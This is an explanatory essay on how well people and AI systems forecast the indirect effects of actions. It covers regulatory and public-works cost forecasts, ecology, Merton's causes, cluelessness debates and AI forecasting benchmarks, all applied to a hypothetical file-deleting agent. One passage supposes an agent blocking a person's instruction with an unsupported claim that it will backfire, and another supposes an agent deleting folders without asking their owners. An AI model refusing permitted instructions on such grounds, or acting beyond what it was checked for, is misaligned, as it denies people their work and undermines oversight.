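Governments underestimate the cost of building things and overestimate the cost of regulating them. Harrington and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on who is likely to complain. An agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead, and neither gains from drawing attention to rising costs. Firms facing a new rule will object if the agency's estimate is too low, but have little reason to object if it is too high. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study did not test it separately from innovation and the other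 causes.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) used 28 published studies to examine how firms had responded to 13 major rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Two of the three researchers worked for the EPA. Firms complied with ten of the rules in ways the agency had not expected. Some paper mills, for example, avoided part of the cost of a water pollution rule by making less bleached paper. The EPA had also expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to a new standard within ten years, but one study found that they had rebuilt only 6%, possibly because they put off the expense.

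These were forecasts of indirect effects, since the cost of a rule depends on how firms respond to it. A forecast of the total cost could be accurate even when the forecast of firms' response was wrong. Power plants traded fewer sulfur permits with other companies than the EPA expected, and relied more on saving permits for later and on trades within the same company. The program still cost about $700 million to $900 million a year at first, within the EPA's forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion. An overseer who checked only the total would have overestimated how well the agency understood the industry.

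Fraas and colleagues could tell for only three of the 13 rules whether the EPA's estimate of total cost was too high or too low. The EPA had probably overestimated the cost of two and was about right on the third, the sulfur program. Its estimates of cost per unit were too high for some rules and too low for others, so Fraas and colleagues drew no general conclusion about bias.

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, also written at the EPA, questions whether the earlier studies had shown any bias. Simpson first argues that most forecasts can be too high even when forecasters are right on average. Suppose nine out of ten similar rules cost $80 million each and the tenth costs $280 million, but nobody can tell in advance which one it will be. An agency that forecasts the average cost, $100 million, for every rule is unbiased, but nine of its ten forecasts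 will be too high.

Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can be misleading too. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the unbiased forecast is again $100 million. That forecast is twice the lower cost and two-thirds of the higher one, so the ratio averages 1.33 and the agency appears to overestimate costs by a third. The public works figures don't have this problem because Flyvbjerg and Bester divided actual cost by forecast cost, a ratio that averages 1 for an unbiased forecaster.

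Simpson then looked for cases with clear figures for total cost both before and after the rule took effect. Only 18 qualified, including seven of the 28 collected by Harrington and colleagues and one from the EPA. A statistical test found no significant bias, but individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth to 11 times the later estimate. The published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns that failing to find bias in such limited data is not strong evidence that there is none, so the direction of the errors is less well established than their size.

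Forecasts of what regulation achieves have a similar record. *Presume Much*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, summarizes reviews by the research group Resources for the Future. Of 22 rules or requirements, regulators overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25%, underestimated those of six and were about right on the other six.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what firms spent to comply. Harrington and colleagues left out indirect costs, such as abandoned investment or higher prices in other industries, because almost nobody had measured them for individual rules. Economic models suggested that these costs could make the long-run cost to society 30% to 50% higher than direct spending, but nobody had checked the models against real outcomes.

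### Social trends and experiments

Social scientists study how people respond to events, and two tournaments tested how well they forecast those responses (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*). The organizers gave 86 teams more than three years of monthly US data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. The teams forecast each measure for each month of the following year, starting in May 2020. Six months later, the organizers supplied newer data for a second tournament, with 120 teams.

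The organizers compared the forecasts with three simple models: the historical average, a straight-line extension of the past trend, and a random walk, which in effect assumes that the latest value will continue. On average, the social scientists did no better than these models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The pandemic may have made that year unusually hard to predict, but for the simple models as well as the social scientists. Teams were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, used simpler models or relied on past data.

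Even a broadly correct theory can also add little to a forecast based on past trends. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* tested theory-based forecasts on 60 questions from a 2021 national survey. The forecasts had a mean squared error of 29.7, against 32.7 for the study's main benchmark, but extending past trends gave the same error as the theory.

Neither study covered forecasts of what would happen if somebody took a particular action. Experiments come closer to this, because they compare people who received some treatment, such as a reminder or a new form, with people who did not. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analyzed five studies in which 640 professional behavioral scientists predicted the results of experiments. The scientists consistently did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that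 the treatment has no effect, and often did worse. They also tended to overestimate how well treatments work.

Other evidence is more favorable. *Can large language models help predict results* mainly tested whether a chatbot helps people forecast, but it also reports how closely people's forecasts matched the effects observed in a behavioral study. The average correlation was 0.61 for researchers and 0.38 for participants in an experiment at the University of Auckland. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the results, and 0 means there was no relationship.

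Both findings can be true because a forecaster may rank treatments correctly but misjudge the size of their effects. Suppose an expert forecasts that three reminder letters will raise tax payments by 12, 8 and 4 percentage points, and they actually raise them by 3, 2 and 1. The forecasts correlate perfectly with the results, but a forecast of no effect would have been closer for every letter. The expert's forecasts would help an agency choose among the letters, but not decide whether any of them is worth the postage. An agent's forecasts could likewise help a person choose which ten deletions to check first, but not decide whether a particular one is safe.

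### Forecasts that reach ten years or more

Few forecasts have a clear outcome a decade later, and fewer still are checked. Simpson describes one exception, a 1989 study that forecast the costs of eight Dutch environmental policies. In 2001, researchers estimated what the policies had cost. The forecasts were too high for five of the eight, but only one was as much as double the later estimate. The forecast total of just over €12 billion was 13% too high.

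An American forecast of similar length was much less accurate. In 2010, the EPA issued a rule requiring fuel companies to use more ethanol and other renewable fuels. The agency expected the switch to ethanol to save a lot of money because it used a projection in which a gallon of gasoline would cost almost twice as much as a gallon of ethanol by 2022. Fraas and colleagues report that the two prices instead stayed close together, which removed much of the expected saving. The agency used only one projection of fuel prices and did not examine how the result would change if that projection was wrong.

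The Dutch total added up eight policies, so errors in opposite directions partly canceled out. The American forecast depended heavily on a single price gap, so an error there affected the whole result. Two cases are too few to show how fast accuracy usually declines with time, but they suggest that the horizon matters less than the intermediate conditions the forecast depends on.

### Where forecasters did better

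Researchers who examined the Dutch forecasts attributed the forecasts' accuracy to the country's relatively good statistics and earlier studies. Good data probably help most when the new case resembles the old ones. The EPA also did well on some narrow questions. For a rule on car manufacturing, its estimate of the cost of reformulating a coat of paint fell within the range firms later reported, although it misjudged how many plants would choose to reformulate.

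Before biologists release a foreign insect to control a weed, they run experiments to forecast indirect harm. Their main concern is that the insect might breed, spread and begin to eat crops or native plants. They test it in quarantine on a range of other plants, starting with the weed's closest relatives, because an insect that specializes in one plant is most likely to accept a similar one.

These tests have generally been a good guide to which plants an insect will attack. For example, officials released a European weevil in North America in the late 1960s to control musk thistle, although tests had shown that it could also breed on related thistles. It later seriously damaged native thistles. People had misjudged how badly the weevil would harm these plants and how much that mattered.

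The biologists' question is much narrower than an environmental assessor's. They ask whether a particular insect will feed on a particular plant, which they can test directly, and they can learn from many earlier releases. Feeding tests show much less about later steps, such as what happens to the animals that eat the new insect. The storage agent's company could run a similarly narrow test by producing the yearly report on a copy of the system without the old folder. That would show whether the report fails, but not whether a program nobody thought to run would also fail.

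### Comparing the records

The table lists these records alongside the British audit of environmental predictions. The figures measure accuracy in different ways, so they cannot be used to rank the fields.

| Field | Sample | Typical error | Direction of error | Speed of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impacts | 865 British predictions, 488 of which auditors could check | 105 of the 488 were inaccurate | Varies; forecasts for US metal mines understated harm | Years to decades, if anyone monitors |
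| Construction costs | Flyvbjerg and Bester: 2,062 projects, not all with cost data | 24% (roads) to 85% (dams) | Too low | Years, when construction ends |
| Use of public works | Same study, with smaller samples | Close on average for roads; 34% for rail | Too high for rail and bus rapid transit | First year of operation |
| Total cost of regulation | Harrington and colleagues: 28 rules | Clearly wrong for 17 rules | Too high for 14, too low for 3 | Years, and only if someone commissions a study |
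| Long-range cost of regulation | Eight Dutch policies | 13% on the total | Too high | About 12 years |
| Social trends | Grossmann and colleagues: 905 forecasts in two tournaments | No better on average than simple models | No single direction reported | Monthly |
| Results of experiments | Bowen: 640 scientists in five studies | No better than simple rules, and often worse | Effects too large | When the experiment ends |

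Large errors are common in all of these fields, so the record of environmental forecasts does not look unusual. The errors are common even in some fields where the outcome is easy to measure and known within months, so fast feedback is not enough to make forecasts accurate. Planners have had decades of evidence about cost overruns, but people who want a project approved have little reason to use it.

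Forecasts err in different directions in different fields, so no single correction works for all of them. Doubling every cost forecast would improve the forecasts for dams but worsen many of those for regulation. A correction has to be based on past forecasts of the same kind, made by people or systems with similar incentives. For an agent that deletes folders, it should be based on the agent's own record of deletions. That record could grow to thousands of cases in the time it takes to build one railway.

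None of these studies sorted forecasts by the number of steps between an action and its effect, so they cannot show how much accuracy falls with each additional step. Where people's responses upset a forecast, as with the farmers and the paper mills, the forecaster had often assumed that they would carry on as before or comply in the expected way. Comparing a detailed forecast with a base rate can at least show whether the detail improves accuracy. If an agent predicts the effects of a deletion no better than the base rate for similar deletions, its detailed account of what will happen next is no reason to trust it further.

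## Why indirect effects are missed

People miss indirect effects for several reasons, and the remedies differ. More data will help a forecaster who lacks a fact, but not one who knows it and chooses to ignore it. Even a careful and honest forecaster can miss effects when the system involves long chains of cause and effect, opposing effects or people's reactions.

### Merton's five causes

Merton's 1936 paper listed five sources of unanticipated consequences: ignorance, error, the pull of immediate interests, basic values, and predictions that change behavior. Econlib describes ignorance and error as the most common.

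Ignorance means that the actor lacks the knowledge needed to forecast the effect. Sometimes nobody has that knowledge. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants in the 1930s because these gases did not burn and were not very poisonous. A more careful safety review at the time would not have found that the gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out only in 1974. In other cases, somebody else has the knowledge. The reporting team knew that its program read the old folder, so the storage agent could have learned this by asking.

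Error means the actor has the relevant facts but reasons badly from them. Merton drew attention to habit, where people assume an action will work because it worked before, even though conditions have changed. Some assessors of US mines made this mistake when they assumed a new mine would behave like an old one nearby. An AI agent that has safely deleted 500 folders marked "temporary" could make it too, by deleting the next one when it belongs to a team that uses the word differently.

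People can ignore an indirect effect because they badly want the immediate result. Chinese officials, for example, stifled research on how the one-child policy would affect the ratio of boys to girls. More information would not have helped, because they were avoiding it. Someone with no stake in the policy would have had to study the effect.

Basic values have a similar effect when people feel bound to act in a certain way whatever the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial, which makes people rich and so weakens their self-denial. This claim covers centuries of religious and economic history, so it is much harder to check than the other cases. Basic values are also hard to separate from immediate interests. Econlib's example of immediate interests is a country that bans abortion on moral grounds despite foreseeing some of the consequences, which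 could equally be an example of basic values.

Merton's last cause is a prediction that changes what people do. In the early twentieth century, experts warned that population growth would lead to mass starvation. According to Econlib, the warnings helped spur the research that raised crop yields and made such a famine unlikely. A prediction can also bring about the outcome it describes, as when a rumor that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails as a result. Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy.

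Predictions of indirect effects are hard to score because people may act on them. If an agent warns that deleting a file will break the yearly report, the reporting team may copy the file first, and the report will run without trouble. The warning will then look like a false alarm even though it prevented the failure. To score it fairly, someone has to record what people did after they heard it.

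### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose a forecast depends on a chain of five links, and the forecaster judges each one correctly 90% of the time. The chance of judging all five correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten links, it falls to 35%. To judge all five links correctly 90% of the time, the forecaster would have to be right about each one roughly 98% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one link doesn't change the chance of a mistake about the others. That assumption fails when several judgments rely on the same source. If an agent bases all five judgments on one company document, it may get them all right when the document is current and all wrong when it is out of date. In that extreme case, the chain is right 90% of the time. At the other extreme, where no two mistakes occur together, the five 10% error rates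 add up to 50%, so the chain is right only half the time.

Shared errors make the whole chain more reliable, but they also make mistakes harder to notice. Five judgments based on the same outdated document will agree, and a reviewer may take that agreement as confirmation.

A forecast can be right even when the forecaster is wrong about some of the links. Suppose the forecast is only whether something will rise or fall, and each mistake reverses the answer, so that two mistakes cancel out. With five independent links and a 90% chance of getting each one right, the forecaster gets the direction right about 66% of the time but the full explanation right only 59% of the time. The forecast for the US sulfur program also had a sound total and a faulty explanation.

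Forecasts of an effect's size can go wrong faster if the errors all push the result in the same direction. If a forecaster multiplies five quantities and overestimates each by 10%, the result is 61% too high. Rail forecasts are further off with only two quantities, because planners tend to underestimate cost and overestimate ridership.

### When an action has opposing effects

An action can affect the same thing in two opposing ways. To predict the overall result, a forecaster must know the strength of each effect as well as its direction. Ecologists have studied this problem in food webs, the networks of who eats whom.

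Suppose officials add a predator to a lake and keep its numbers at the new level. The predator eats a small fish, the prey, and a larger fish, the consumer, which also eats the prey. The predator therefore harms the prey population by eating prey but also helps it by eating consumers.

Four numbers describe how strong these effects are:

- *b* is how much the prey falls for each unit of added predator, because the predator eats it.
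- *d* is how much the consumer falls for each unit of added predator.
- *a* is how much the prey falls for each extra unit of consumer.
- *e* is how much the consumer rises for each extra unit of prey.

Let *n* be the prey's total change and *c* the consumer's, both per unit of added predator. Assume that responses are linear, so that doubling a cause doubles its effect. The prey loses *b* to the predator and changes by −*a* for each unit by which the consumer changes. The consumer loses *d* to the predator and changes by *e* for each unit by which the prey changes:

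n = −b − ac

c = −d + en

Putting the second equation into the first gives:

n = −b − a(−d + en) = ad − b − aen

Collecting the terms in *n* on the left gives n(1 + ae) = ad − b, and so:

n = (ad − b) / (1 + ae)

The prey gains *ad* from having fewer consumers and loses *b* directly, so it increases only if *ad* is larger than *b*. The denominator accounts for feedback, because extra prey feed the remaining consumers, which then reduce the gain by eating more prey. Feedback makes the change smaller but cannot reverse it, so predicting its direction does not require measuring *e*.

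Let *a* = 0.8, *d* = 0.7 and *e* = 0.5. Then *ad* is 0.56 and 1 + *ae* is 1.4. If *b* is 0.5, the prey changes by 0.06 / 1.4, or +0.043. If *b* is 0.6, it changes by −0.04 / 1.4, or −0.029. Raising *b* by 20% turns a small increase into a small decrease. A team that had measured *b* as 0.55, give or take 10%, could not predict whether the prey would increase or decrease.

Both changes are small here, so getting the direction wrong might not matter much. Larger errors are more dangerous. If the team estimated *b* at 0.5 but it was really 1.0, they would forecast a slight increase, but the prey would fall by 0.31 for each unit of predator. Forecasts of the direction are much more reliable when one effect is clearly larger than the other. If *b* were only 0.1, the prey would increase even if the team's estimate was off by a factor of five.

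The ecologist Peter Yodzis argued in 1988 that whole food webs have this problem. Mougi (2017) explains in *Spatial complexity enhances predictability in food webs* that indirect effects can mask or reverse a direct one, and that errors in estimating interaction strengths can easily reverse the forecast. In *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013) give a general formula, I = −J⁻¹K, where K contains the new species' direct effects, J describes how the existing species affect one another's growth, and I is the total effect on each species. Inverting J adds up the effects along every route through the web, including feedback loops. The formula holds only for small, lasting changes, and the equation for *n* above is a simple case of it. Aufderheide and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that forecasts for webs of more than 25 species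 were practically impossible without very detailed data.

They illustrated the method with Gatun Lake in Panama, where people had introduced the peacock bass, a predatory fish. For 12 groups of species, they compared the direction of change in the model with the direction biologists had observed. The model was right for nine groups. It wrongly showed the black tern and a group of small fish increasing, and the blackbelt cichlid decreasing.

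The model made three errors. It wrongly forecast two increases, which were its only results that Aufderheide and colleagues considered counterintuitive, and it failed to forecast the cichlid's increase, the only real change they described that way. Basic ecological reasoning could have supplied the nine correct forecasts, so the model added nothing to it in this lake. But this was an illustration using rough estimates based on body size, and Aufderheide and colleagues think better measurements might have corrected the errors.

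Real ecosystems also seem to be more predictable than this theory suggests. Mougi points out that sea urchins usually decline where sea otters increase, and elk usually increase where wolves decline, as the direct effects would suggest. One possible explanation, based on Mougi's simulations, is that when animals can move between habitats, some of the disturbance spreads elsewhere before it can return through indirect routes, so the direct effect is more likely to prevail. This works only when habitats are moderately connected, because habitats that are connected too tightly behave like a single food web and the indirect effects return. The simulations covered only local disturbances, so they do not show what happens when a change such as climate warming affects every habitat at once.

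In some networks, the direction of an indirect effect can be forecast without measuring the strength of any link. *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* (Giordano and Altafini, 2017) proves this for a class that includes mutualistic networks, in which species benefit one another. An effect that travels only through beneficial links stays beneficial, however many links there are. The direction of an effect is therefore not always hard to forecast through a long chain, and it can be hard to forecast through a short one if another chain has the opposite effect.

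Measurements are most useful where effects oppose each other, and some measurements matter far more than others. In the food webs that Aufderheide and colleagues simulated, it was most important to measure the death and feeding rates of long-lived top predators that eat many species. An overseer could similarly ask an agent whether anything might counteract its intended effect. For example, deleting old files reduces storage use, but storage use could rise if teams lose trust in the shared system and start keeping private copies. The agent would then need to estimate how many teams would do so, rather than just list more possible effects.

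### How people adapt

The teams that keep private copies are adapting to the agent's action. People can adapt more deliberately than fish because they can read a new rule and look for a way around it. For example, after Vermont banned roadside billboards in 1968 to protect its scenery, some businesses put up enormous sculptures. Econlib reports that one car dealership had a twelve-foot gorilla holding up a real Volkswagen Beetle.

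A forecaster needs to know how much of the intended effect such responses cancel. If a safety rule would save 100 lives with no change in behavior, but riskier behavior causes 20 deaths, the offset is 20%. The rule backfires only if the offset exceeds 100%. A few odd sculptures in Vermont probably produce an offset far below 100%, though Econlib gives no measurements.

Mexico City's driving ban is a well-measured case of a large offset. In 1989, the city banned most cars from the roads on one weekday a week, according to the last digit of the license plate. If drivers had left their cars at home on that day, weekday driving in those cars would have fallen by about a fifth. In *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (2008), the economist Lucas Davis used frequent readings from the city's monitoring stations and found no evidence of improvement for any of the pollutants.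 Other data indicated that the ban had increased the number of vehicles in use and shifted the mix toward more polluting ones. A household that bought a second car with a different last digit on its plate could drive every day, and a cheap second car was likely to be old.

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully, and that this had canceled out the lives saved by American car safety rules, partly through more pedestrian deaths. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) with data on seat belt use across the United States. They found that wearing seat belts reduced traffic deaths overall. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive less carefully. But belts saved fewer lives than the federal road safety agency had estimated.

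The difference may come from how much each policy inconvenienced people. Losing the use of a car every week is a serious inconvenience that people can avoid by getting a second car. Wearing a seat belt is a minor inconvenience, so drivers have little to avoid. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but it may be useful to ask whom an action inconveniences and how easily those people could get around it.

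### The warning that a reform will backfire

"It will backfire" is also a stock argument against reform. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted two centuries of arguments against reform into three groups. Opponents said a reform would worsen the problem it was meant to solve, change nothing, or endanger what earlier reforms had achieved. They used these arguments against the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state. Hirschman accepted that some reforms do backfire, but thought opponents claimed this far more often than it happened. The claim is attractive because it lets someone oppose a reform while appearing to share its aims.

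Econlib's account of oil tankers makes such a claim without enough evidence to support it. After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, many coastal states made tanker operators liable for unlimited damages. Shell responded by hiring independent ships to deliver oil to the United States instead of using its own. Oil specialists worried that other reputable companies would leave too, and that careless operators with leaky ships would replace them. The article concludes that spills will become more likely. But the only response it reports as having happened is Shell's, and it gives no figures on spills. It also leaves out an opposing effect, since unlimited liability gives the remaining operators a strong reason to be careful.

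In the prey equation, an action backfires only if its indirect effect works against the direct one and is larger. A forecast of backfire has to establish both. If an agent objects that a person's instruction will backfire, the overseer should ask for the same evidence as for a forecast that the instruction will succeed. Otherwise the agent could block almost any instruction with a plausible story, and leaving things as they are has indirect consequences too.

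### Whether unforeseen effects cancel out

Even a forecaster who allows for all of these problems will leave some effects out. In a debate about cluelessness, meaning our inability to know the overall consequences of what we do, philosophers have examined whether the missing effects can be ignored on the grounds that they are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out.

James Lenman started the modern debate in 2000 with an argument against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness* sets the argument out in nine steps, which reduce to six:

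1. Acts that affect who is born usually have vast consequences that nobody can trace.
2. Many serious acts affect who is born, and many trivial acts lead to others that do.
3. The consequences people can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, people can therefore hardly ever know whether an act is right. This applies even to Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust.
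6. But that decision was plainly wrong, so consequentialism is false.

Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes Lenman's example of a bandit who spares a pregnant woman in what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. The woman turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

Some philosophers reject the first step because they think most effects fade over time. Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* that even helping someone across a road delays other people by a few seconds. That can change which child a couple conceives, and everything the child later does is then a consequence of the help. Shiller defends fading with an analogy. If you put a chosen card on top of a deck and then shuffle fairly, your choice does not affect the odds of drawing any particular card. If enough events in nature are truly random, our acts may likewise have little effect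 on the odds of events far in the future. In that case, the bandit's mercy would still affect which people were born later, but would barely change the odds that someone like Hitler would come to power. Whether nature contains that kind of randomness is an open question.

Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that unforeseen effects that do not fade do not actually cancel out either. As a simple model, suppose an act has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 and independent of the others. Many will cancel, but the total will typically be about 80 away from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. If the foreseen benefit was 1, the total of the unforeseen effects will almost certainly be larger, whether good or bad.

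Greaves nevertheless thinks unforeseen effects often cancel in expectation. This argument replaces Lenman's fourth step, because it judges acts by their expected consequences, not their actual ones. It assumes that for every story in which helping someone across the road leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. It also assumes that when the evidence for two possibilities is perfectly balanced, a person should consider them equally likely. It follows that the unforeseen effects add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts, so the choice should depend on the foreseeable effects.

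Lenman objects to the second premise, the principle of indifference, because it can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book with a single-color cover from a shelf. Dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a chance of one half, but dividing them into ten colors gives it one tenth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but argues that some narrower version must be true, because otherwise nobody would have grounds for giving an unfamiliar coin an even chance of landing heads. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that the principle has no independent defense but argues that all practical reasoning depends on it.

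Greaves does not extend this reassurance to cases of "complex cluelessness", in which there are reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better, other reasons to think that they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is giving people bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably affects population size, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The evidence on the two sides is not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

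Philosophers disagree about what to do in such cases. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) suggests that the evidence may support a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Under a rule Mogensen considers plausible, a person should prefer one act to another only if it does better on every set of probabilities in that range. Someone who cared only about doing the most good might then have no reason to prefer a malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues develop formal rules for setting aside the consequences a person is clueless about. Greaves observes that choosing a job or setting a tax rate raises the same problem, and that most people make such decisions without being paralyzed.

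The storage company only has to decide whether it can assign a value of zero to the effects its agent leaves out, and it can do that without settling this debate. The answer depends on the balance of evidence in Greaves's argument, which a record of past surprises can upset. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if there is clear reason to think it more likely after one act than another, even if it remains very unlikely. By that definition, a company that knows deletions tend to cause unpleasant surprises can foresee those surprises as a group, although it cannot predict what the next one will be.

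Suppose an agent expects to save $100 by deleting each of several folders and foresees no harm. The company's records show that 2% of similar deletions caused unforeseen damage averaging $4,000, while 1% brought an unforeseen benefit averaging $200. The expected damage is $80 and the expected unforeseen benefit is $2, so each deletion is worth about $22. If the average damage were $6,000, the agent should leave the folders alone, even though it foresaw no harm.

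When an agent changes a system that already works, the unforeseen effects may well be harmful more often than helpful. People have spent years adjusting the system to their needs, so a change made without knowledge of those adjustments is more likely to break something than to improve it. But a company should check this against its records, because inaction can also cause unforeseen harm, such as when hackers steal files that the company no longer needed but never deleted.

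The one-sided errors in forecasts for mines and public works are weaker evidence here, because they mostly concern effects that forecasters had listed but misjudged, and because errors in forecasts of regulatory costs may run in the opposite direction. The mine and public works forecasts still show that errors can be one-sided without anyone intending it.

Even a slight tendency for unforeseen effects to be harmful matters over many decisions. Suppose 51% of unforeseen effects cost $1 and 49% gain $1, all independently. Over 100 effects, the expected loss is $2, which is hard to detect because chance typically moves the total by about $8. Over 10,000 effects, the expected loss is $200, and chance typically moves the total by about $80. A tendency this small therefore matters for an agent that deletes thousands of folders a year, although a person who deletes a few dozen could reasonably ignore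 it.

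## How well AI systems forecast events and the effects of actions

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. They are much worse at forecasting an action's effects when those effects depend on what other people decide at the same time. An agent built on such a system could therefore forecast public events very well and still misjudge the effects of deleting something.

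### Forecasting events

Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, has run tournaments between professional forecasters and AI systems since 2024, as part of a program now called FutureEval. The AI systems, known as bots, are built around language models, most of them by outside developers. Metaculus reports, based on the developer's description, that GreeneiBot2, which won in spring 2026, searches the news with several tools, uses language models to make forecasts, and combines the forecasts from many runs.

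That spring, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. The answers to all the questions were known by the end of May.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the next tournament, the professionals' combined forecast beat that of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time.

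About 100 questions are too few to reveal a small difference between the teams, so this does not prove that they are equally good. In spring, when the bots finished 1.25 points behind, the data were consistent with anything from a 4.87-point deficit to a 2.37-point lead. The best individual people also remain ahead of the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

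ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Programs generate the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. As the research group Epoch AI points out, a model cannot have memorized the answers, because nobody knows them when the questions are asked.

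ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

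AI seems to have caught up with superforecasters slightly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

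The comparison has two weaknesses. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that forecasts from 2024 are no substitute for having superforecasters compete now. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

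The other weakness is that forecasters can see the market price when they answer a market question. Dominus (2026) analyzed the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11 and found none that had demonstrably beaten that price. A system with little forecasting skill could therefore come close to the superforecasters on these questions by staying near the price. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence of parity because bots and professionals answered the same questions at the same time, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

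These results are for complete forecasting systems. A language model that has to answer from memory does far worse. Li, Li and Cong (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, 2026) gave six models only the text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search. On questions settled after June 2025, four older Claude models (versions 4.1 to 4.6) had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.216. Newer models would probably do better, but an agent that estimates the risk of a deletion without looking anything up works under similar conditions.

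### Why this skill may not carry over

Tournament questions leave out much of the work of forecasting an indirect consequence, because someone else has already identified the possible outcome and specified how to judge it. A bot asked whether OpenAI will file to go public doesn't have to think of that possibility itself, but the storage agent has to realize that a yearly report might exist before it can estimate the chance of breaking it.

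Tournament questions also tend to concern events that journalists cover, and the bots rely heavily on news searches. The effects of an agent's action can depend on details that the news doesn't cover, such as which program reads which folder. Tournament questions also usually look ahead a few months at most, so a forecaster can often do well by expecting little to change. Metaculus tells its own bots in their standard prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This is sensible advice for an observer, but it is less useful for predicting the effects of an agent's action, because the action itself changes the status quo.

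The biggest difference is that a tournament forecaster does nothing to affect the outcome, while an agent needs to know what will happen because of its action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains why even a correct forecast of what will happen *if* something else happens can fail to show cause and effect. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that the economy is likely to be weak if the Democrats win the next election. The reason might be that the economy is already weak, which leads voters to choose the Democrats, and that it stays weak afterward. In that case, the forecast would not show that electing Democrats harms the economy.

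Company records can mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose employees deleted 400 old folders last year, asking each folder's owner first, and only four deletions broke anything. That 1% rate applies only to deletions that somebody had checked. An agent that relies on it and deletes without asking could cause trouble far more often, even with identical folders.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. To measure causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from that point many times to see what would have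 happened, which is impossible with real events such as elections.

### Forecasting when other people also act

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on forecasting the effects of actions. It studies "event worlds", where several actors make their own decisions, things can change even if the agent does nothing, and the agent sees only a partial log of what happens. In an office storage system, for example, the log may show that someone opened a file in January, but not that they plan to open it again next January.

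One test used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. An army ordered into an empty province enters if nobody interferes, but if a rival sends an equally strong army there too, neither gets in. The researchers used records of games between people who could not exchange messages, and kept only the 99.7% of games that a program implementing the rules could replay exactly.

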